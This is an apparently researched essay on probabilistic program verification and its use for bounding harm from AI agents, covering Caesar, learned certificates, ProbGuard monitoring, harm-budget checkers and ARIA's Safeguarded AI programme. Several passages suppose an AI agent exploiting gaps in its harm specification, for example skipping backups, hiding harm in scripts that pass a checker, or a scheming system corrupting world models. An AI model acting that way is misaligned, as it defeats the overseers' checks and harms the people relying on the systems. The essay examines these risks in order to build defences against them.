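The paper's tool, DDSolve, does the whole wp calculation on such diagrams. It also uses an SMT solver to remove paths that cannot occur, such as one that requires a whole number to be both below 1 and above 3. In one example, this reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

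DDSolve and Caesar do better on different problems. Caesar solves the programs from its own test collection within 0.1 seconds, which is less time than DDSolve needs to start. DDSolve handles much larger versions of problems that can be scaled up, raising the limit from 5 to 25 participants in a distributed protocol and from 5 to hundreds of list entries in some programs. It did worse than Caesar on a program that copies list entries to the right, because it failed to remove the redundant paths. DDSolve also handles expectations that multiply variables together, but its running time on these is hard to predict.

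The tests ran on a machine with 24 processor cores and 256 GB of memory. DDSolve was often 5 to 16 times faster on all 24 cores than on one. When both tools could use enough cores, DDSolve was clearly faster than Storm on two of three groups of programs, and neither was clearly faster on the third.

These problems are larger than before, but the programs are short. Every program in the paper's appendix has fewer than 20 lines, and going from 5 participants to 25 only changes a number in the code. For some programs, the tool can unroll the loop until the result stops changing, so nobody has to find an invariant. For the others, people supplied the bounds for k-induction by hand. Most programs with nested loops also had to be rewritten by hand as a single loop before k-induction could handle them.

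The field's overall progress is hard to judge because there is no standard set of test programs. Caesar's developers give this as their reason for not including a new performance evaluation in their 2026 paper. The DDSolve tests combine programs from Caesar's collection and other papers with some that DDSolve's developers wrote or adapted, and two of those four developers also work on Caesar.

### Finding invariants

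Caesar checks invariants but does not find them. Separate tools can find them for some kinds of loop. Many of these tools start from a *template*, a formula with unknown coefficients, and solve for the coefficients, as we solved for the repair agent's reserve $c$.

Other tools alternate between guessing and checking. Suppose the first guess is $c = 0.015$. The SMT solver returns a counterexample, a state in which a repair is pending and no harm has been done. The tool then requires the test to hold in that state, which means $0.01 + c/2 \le c$, and looks for a new $c$ that satisfies this inequality. Here one counterexample is enough. In general, each counterexample rules out some of the remaining candidates, but the search may not end. If no formula that fits the chosen template works, the tool has to try a more complicated template, such as one that treats small and large values of a variable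 separately.

A tool can also learn candidates from data. It runs the program many times from different starting states, records the average results, and fits a formula to them. The fitted formula is only a guess, but the usual test can confirm or reject it. Sampling tends to miss rare disasters, though, and when it does, the fitted formula is far too low. The test would reject that formula, but the data would give little indication of what to try next.

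The developers of Caesar plan to add such methods, and also want to use large language models to suggest invariants. This is a natural use for language models because Caesar checks their suggestions in the same way as a person's, so a wrong one wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof. A language model could also suggest a form that no template includes, such as the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ in the coupon collector's running time. But if a language model also writes the harm function or the program that describes the agent's surroundings, Caesar cannot check whether they are right.

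### Quantities that vary continuously

So far, every random choice has had outcomes that can be listed, even if the list is infinite. Models of physical systems often use *continuous distributions*, in which a quantity such as a temperature can take any value in a range. The wp rule for a random draw then contains an integral instead of a sum, and SMT solvers cannot handle integrals in general.

Caesar can get around this with *Riemann sums*. Suppose a sensor error $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and causes $u^2$ units of harm. The exact expected harm is 1/3. To bound it, we divide the range into small, equal pieces. Averaging the highest harm in each piece gives an upper bound, and averaging the lowest gives a lower bound.

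| Number of pieces | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.285 | 0.385 |
| 100 | 0.328 | 0.338 |
| 1,000 | 0.3328 | 0.3338 |

Both bounds are valid for any number of pieces, so the proof remains sound despite the approximation. The approximation amounts to drawing a piece at random and then taking the worst or best point within it, which the rules for nondeterminism already cover. Researchers have used the method in Caesar to bound the expected value of a sum of several such random numbers.

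Using more pieces makes the formulas longer, and having several continuous quantities multiplies the number of combinations. Three quantities with 100 pieces each give a million combinations. A distribution with no upper limit, such as a bell curve, needs a separate argument for its tail, where the most harmful values may be. Caesar's developers expect continuous distributions to be an obstacle to using it on larger software projects, particularly in machine learning, and plan to build a library of common ones.

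### Checking the checker

A bound proved with Caesar is only as reliable as the rules built into the tool, and the proofs behind such rules can contain mistakes. In 2022, for instance, Batz and colleagues published a revised version of their completeness paper to correct technical problems in two of its proofs. Translating a proof rule into HeyVL can also introduce errors, which could make Caesar accept false bounds.

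In *Securing the Foundations of an Intermediate Language for Probabilistic Program Verification*, presented at the conference Interactive Theorem Proving, Bøving and Matheja (2026) use the proof assistant Lean to check every step of their proofs. They start from the basic definitions of probability theory and build up Markov decision processes, including the probabilities of their infinite runs. They then prove that the wp and wlp rules give the correct expected values for programs with loops, nondeterminism and observations. Finally, they define HeyVL in Lean and prove that several existing translations into HeyVL are correct.

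The work also led to a better rule for loops. The original translation had to consider all possible values of every variable when testing an invariant, even those the loop never changes, such as `packets` and `maxTries` in the transmission protocol. The new rule can leave such variables at the values they had before the loop, so it accepts some correct invariants that the old one rejected.

Users can also do proofs in Lean that are too difficult for an SMT solver. Bøving and Matheja give the example of a loop that flips a fair coin on each pass and either halves a whole number $y$ or reduces it by 1, until $y$ reaches zero. The expected number of passes is at most $y + \log_2 y$. To prove this in Caesar, the user has to supply facts about logarithms, possibly as axioms that nobody has checked. In Lean, the proof takes about 11 lines and uses only facts that Lean has verified.

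The Lean proofs are about the language HeyVL and the proof rules written in it. They do not cover Z3 or Caesar's Rust code, so a bug in either could still lead Caesar to accept a false bound.

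## From verified programs to AI systems

Suppose Caesar and Z3 have no such bugs, and Caesar accepts the proof that the repair agent's expected harm is at most 0.02. That is a fact about a short program. An operator wants to know about an agent that works on real servers, and getting from one to the other takes four premises:

- The world model covers the ways in which harm can arise.
- The harm function measures what matters.
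- The policy in the proof is the policy that runs, which requires that somebody can analyse it.
- The proof is correct.

The logics guarantee only that the proof is correct, and the other premises can still be false. Suppose each real attempt also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying a database, which counts as 1,000 units of harm, and the program omits this risk. That adds 0.01 units per attempt, so the true expected harm is 0.04, twice the proved bound. The bound would also be misleading if `harm` counted disconnected customers but not deleted log files. If a language model chooses the agent's commands, the line "with probability 1/2" might be somebody's guess about how well it chooses.

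Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10. A sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9, or level 10 if the proof is short enough for people to read and check. The repair agent's proof is already at level 10 by that standard. World models and specifications have separate scales, and improving the proof doesn't raise a system's level on either.

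### Objections to the world model

Andrew Dickson has argued that formal verification will not give strong guarantees about AI systems in the physical world, because a proof is about a model and our models of complicated things are rough. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover. Engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about a defective transistor in the lander's computer. Dickson also doubts that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine safe, because predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would mean simulating an entire human body. Nora Ammann answers the critique point by point in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

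Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if the model doesn't specify the exact temperature. Program logics use nondeterminism to leave such values unspecified. Someone who cannot measure the repair agent's harm rate, but is sure that it never exceeds 0.03, still gets a true bound of 0.06. For the virus, Ammann proposes checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the DNA sequence if any pair could let the virus into a cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body.

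This handles imprecision much better than omission. A wide range for the harm rate doesn't compensate for a database missing from the program. Similarly, the protein check would pass a virus that destroys wheat, because it covers only human cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a verifier can take doubts about the model into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. We can extend this to expected harm if harm never exceeds some cap $B$. The runs in which the model stays right contribute at most the proved bound $b$, and each of the others does at most $B$ units of harm, so

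$$\text{true expected harm} \;\le\; b + \big(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n\big) \cdot B.$$

Suppose the proved bound is 0.02, the run lasts 1,000 steps and the cap is 1,000 units. Even if the model is wrong once in a million steps, the second term is about 1, fifty times the proved bound. When the possible harm is severe, the guarantee therefore depends mostly on $\varepsilon$, and the logics cannot prove anything about $\varepsilon$.

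Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least means writing them down. This seems right, but another of their arguments is weaker. They say that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But an attacker only has to predict the effects of one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every way things could go wrong. The attacker's model may also be inside a neural network, where people cannot audit it.

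Imperfect models can still be very useful. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Dickson would call such figures estimates, and has said that the case for formal methods would be much more reasonable if it were limited to estimates. A bound on expected harm is guaranteed to hold only in the model, so it is at best an estimate of expected harm in the world.

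The two sides are closer on which systems the approach could work for. Ammann thinks it suits areas with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but does not expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* goes further, concluding that with current models and methods, quantitative and formal verification cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems, though more research may change this. Its drafting committee included three supporters of the approach, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who also co-authored the 2024 position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues.

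### Objections to the harm function

The main objection is that no formal definition will match what people mean by harm, and that a capable system will find cases where the two differ. Learning the definition from data does not obviously help. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data cannot identify a single reward function, and that people usually cannot interpret the learned function.

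Ammann replies that a safety specification does not have to capture human values as a whole. It can define the states a particular system must not enter, while a separate specification covers performance. It can also apply to a whole system instead of its parts. For example, nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to define.

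This is a good answer for an electricity grid, where engineers already know which voltages are dangerous. But for an agent with a wide choice of actions, anything missing from the list of forbidden states counts as harmless. Even under a fixed bound, the agent may have reasons to cause harm that the harm function omits. If skipping backups saves time and the harm function doesn't count missing backups, the fastest repair policy that meets the bound will skip them.

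AI systems may help find such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them generate cases in which two candidate specifications give different results. In one such case, the repair agent might delete a log file, freeing the disk space needed for a repair. People would still have to decide whether the deletion counts as harm.

### Why a large network resists the wp rules

A neural network is a program, so the wp rules apply to it in principle. In a simple kind of network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This is an assignment followed by an `if`. Working backwards through 100 such units can produce $2^{100}$ cases, or about $10^{30}$. Decision diagrams merge cases that lead to the same result, but the weights of a trained network rarely produce such cases. Large language models have billions of weights and tend to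 use smooth functions in place of the `if`. These functions put exponentials into the formulas, and an SMT solver may then fail to reach an answer.

The state is also too large. A language model's next action can depend on all the text so far, and an invariant has to pass its test for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are $10^{5000}$ texts of 1,000 tokens. We could guess an invariant for the repair agent because `done` and `harm` have clear meanings, but in general nobody knows which of a network's internal values correspond to "the repair is pending".

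Researchers have tried to avoid this analysis by training a second network to act as the invariant, replacing the agent with a much smaller model, or checking the network's proposals instead of the network itself.

### Learned certificates

Controllers for physical systems are the easiest case, because a few numbers such as position and speed can describe the state. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, study systems that a controller steers while random noise disturbs them. The system should reach a target region without entering an unsafe one. To prove that it does so with probability at least 0.95, they look for a *certificate*, a function $V$ of the state with these properties:

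- $V$ is never negative, and is at most 1 in every starting state.
- $V$ is at least 20 in every unsafe state.
- Outside the unsafe and target regions, $V$ falls on average as time passes.

$V$ starts at 1 or less, so by the same supermartingale bound that Bengio and colleagues use, it has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. Dividing $V$ by 20 gives a quantitative invariant for the harm function that is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere.

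Here $V$ is a neural network. The conditions must hold in every state, not just the sample states used in training, so Kong and colleagues split the state space into cells and calculate guaranteed bounds on $V$ and its average rate of change in each cell. Training then reduces the worst possible violation in each cell. If the total across cells reaches zero, the conditions hold everywhere and the proof is complete.

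They compared this with an earlier method on an artificial random process with an adjustable number of dimensions. Every completed run proved a bound of 0.95.

| Dimensions | Cells | Time | Time with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes | out of memory |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes | skipped |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours | skipped |

The fifth dimension made the calculation 27 times longer. If each further dimension did the same, ten dimensions would take about 50,000 years.

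Kong and colleagues can also train a controller and its certificate together. Their most realistic example is the XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, which has to move from near-hover to forward flight. Training took about 23 hours with a three-variable state, and the certificate again proved a success probability of at least 0.95. The controller succeeded in every simulation, so it may be much better than the bound. But a useful certificate would have to prove a much higher probability, because a 5% risk of failure per transition is far too high for an aircraft.

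For ten dimensions, they check the conditions at a million random points instead of using cells, which takes about a minute and a half. The reported success probability of 0.999994 holds only if the certificate is valid across the whole state space, but the method allows it to fail in up to about 0.013% of that space, as measured by the sampling distribution. Even a region that small can matter if the system often passes through it. Certificates with only ordinary training failed the check in every case.

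### Small models of agents

An agent built on a language model has no short list of variables. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) avoids this problem by placing the language model in a very small environment. One task is to cross a frozen lake of 16 squares without falling into a hole. The ice is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time.

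Their tool describes the current square to the language model in a prompt and reads an action from the reply. It then adds every square that action could lead to, and repeats this until there are no new squares. This produces a small Markov chain, and the model checker Storm calculates the exact probability of an accident in it. The size of the language model does not matter, because the tool uses only its reply for each square.

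The method works only if the language model has no memory of its earlier actions and always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Gross and colleagues fix the random seeds to make the replies repeatable. An agent with memory would again have far too many states. The small open models in the experiments generally did worse than policies trained with reinforcement learning. That result is from 2025 and is weak evidence about newer models, but the memory restriction applies to them too. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies the same kind of model checking to the text a language model generates.

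*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) allows for larger worlds by estimating the Markov chain from data. For a household robot, experts choose a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state of the chain. The tool then counts the transitions between states over many runs of the robot. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of this transition is about 17%.

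While the agent works, the model checker PRISM calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the tool adds a warning to the agent's prompt or stops the agent. In household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed about 80% as many tasks as before. A stricter version that stopped the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but completed fewer tasks.

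Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the tool in a driving simulator, on a system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, the tool warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead. In one scenario, though, the warning came a hundredth of a second before the car broke the rule, too late to act on.

These improvements are measured, not proved bounds. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues have a theorem that bounds the error in the calculated probability once there is enough data. But the data required grows with the square of a number that is between $10^7$ and $10^8$ for driving, and they collected 30 runs per scenario. They say this is far too few to certify the models, and that they aimed to find out whether the warnings were useful.

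Even with more data, the theorem would still assume that the agent is a Markov chain over the chosen states, so that a robot whose stove has been on for nine minutes behaves just like one whose stove has been on for one. Rare events are also difficult to estimate. The tool adds 1 to the count of every transition that the experts allow, to avoid treating unseen transitions as impossible. If a state has four permitted successors and 184 observations, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%. For a rare disaster, this number comes from the added 1 and not from any evidence about the disaster.

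The learned model can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them. A Markov chain learned from earlier traffic would then give the wrong probabilities, and so would one learned from an earlier version of the agent.

### Checking what the network proposes

A verifier can also check each output the network proposes instead of analysing the network itself. Suppose a language model writes a twenty-line repair script. The wp rules can handle a program of this size, so the verifier can calculate an upper bound on the script's expected harm and run the script only if the bound is low enough.

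A limit on each script does not limit the total, since a hundred scripts with an expected harm of 0.02 each could have a total expected harm of 2. But the checker can keep a budget that starts at, say, 0.1. It rejects any script whose bound exceeds what is left and subtracts the bound of every script it approves. The total expected harm is then at most 0.1, because the harm so far plus the remaining budget never rises on average. That sum is an ordinary invariant, with the language model treated as a nondeterministic choice. The bound therefore holds however the language model picks its scripts, even if it picks them to cause harm, as long as the world model is right and the scripts are the language model's only way to act.

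The system also needs a fallback for when the checker rejects a script. Ammann describes a design with an advanced controller and a simple, cautious backup. A monitor checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next two steps, and if it couldn't, the monitor hands control to the backup. Nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe. This reduces the problem to short time horizons, which partly weakens Dickson's complaint that guarantees will hold only over short periods. For the repair agent, the backup might be to stop and call an engineer, which works as long as the engineer can still restore the database.

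A capable system might hide something harmful in a script that passes the check. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the script is the only correct solution, so that the system can either give that solution or decline, a one-bit choice. This would be hard to apply to repair scripts, because there are many ways to write one. Ammann also mentions a looser version that limits how much choice the system has.

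Dickson also objects that a proof about one machine is worthless if a different machine is running. Ammann answers this by tying the proof to the system with cryptographic authentication, on hardware that reveals tampering. People then have to trust the hardware too.

Existing checkers for language-model agents are simpler. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe AgentSpec and GuardAgent, which compare an agent's actions with explicit safety rules, such as a ban on opening certain records, and ShieldAgent, which also estimates how relevant each rule is. Such rules can block a forbidden action, but they don't quantify the harm that a long series of permitted actions may cause.

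No published work appears to bound the expected harm of a deployed frontier model with these logics. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (August 2026) found only one study of probabilistic safety, *ProbGuard*, among those it included. None of the included studies applied PCTL model checking to the plans of language-model agents. The survey recommends this as a next step, for requirements such as a probability below 0.01 that an agent reads data without first logging in. The nearest results are exact probabilities for small language models on a 16-square lake and the 0.95 bound for a process with five variables. Both concern the probability of reaching an unsafe state, not how much harm follows.

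### ARIA's change of direction

Through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA set out in 2024 to build AI systems that act only through a verified gatekeeper. It hoped a successful demonstration would lead to broad agreement that powerful AI should always work this way. The plan included £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning.

The agency cancelled that part in 2025. In ARIA's November interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected. Many of the abilities that the £18 million was meant to produce seemed likely to arrive soon anyway, and he had expected to turn down every applicant.

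Ammann, who was the director by May 2026, wrote in a revised thesis that the programme also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to build software and infrastructure with proofs of correctness. The £18 million has gone to an open-source toolkit in which people and AI agents can write models, specifications and proofs. In May the toolkit was fully funded, but some of the money for applications was still available. The programme ends in late 2027.

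ARIA lists 22 funded projects on theory. Several are closely related to the logics described here, including projects on supermartingale certificates, a quantitative logic for machine learning, and types for analysing probabilistic programs.

The first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for systems such as power grids and air traffic control, which now send data over the open internet. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, is a precedent. Its verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

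A firewall is a good candidate for proof for some of the same reasons as a privacy algorithm. Its designers can say exactly what it should block, and they control most of what the proof has to describe. The programme has moved towards problems where the world model and the specification are easier to get right. It still plans to extend the methods to physical systems with neural controllers, but its first results will probably be more about software that AI writes than about the harm an AI agent does.

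### When proofs become cheap

Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs, but expects little help with models and specifications until AI is dangerously capable. Progress on proofs has been fast enough to change ARIA's plans. An AI system that writes a proof does not have to be trustworthy, because people can check the proof with a few hundred lines of code they wrote themselves. Dalrymple also notes that a proof checker is much harder to game than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case, while a program can pass tests by handling only the cases they include.

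Models and specifications have no such checker. Ammann expects AI systems to help people write them by suggesting changes and finding surprising consequences. But Ammann argues against leaving the whole job to AI, because a mistaken or scheming system could then put errors in the model itself. As proof search scales up, Ammann writes in the revised thesis, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore goes to tools that help people audit those specifications and assumptions.

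A flawed world model can become more dangerous when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose an AI system generates 1,000 repair policies, each with a true expected harm of 0.04, and errors in the world model make one in a hundred appear to have an expected harm of only 0.02. Someone who tries a single policy will most likely fail to prove a bound of 0.02, and will be right to reject the policy. A search that continues until a proof succeeds will need about a hundred attempts. Because the proof succeeds only for policies whose harm the model underestimates, the search will return a policy with a correct proof and twice the permitted expected harm.

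One safeguard is to test the model against data that played no part in the search. Another is to monitor the system in use and compare what happens with what the model predicts. Ammann's programme also plans to support this kind of monitoring. If the repair agent's harm rate were 0.05 instead of 0.01, a few hundred attempts would probably reveal it, but a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying a database would most likely go unnoticed until a database was destroyed.
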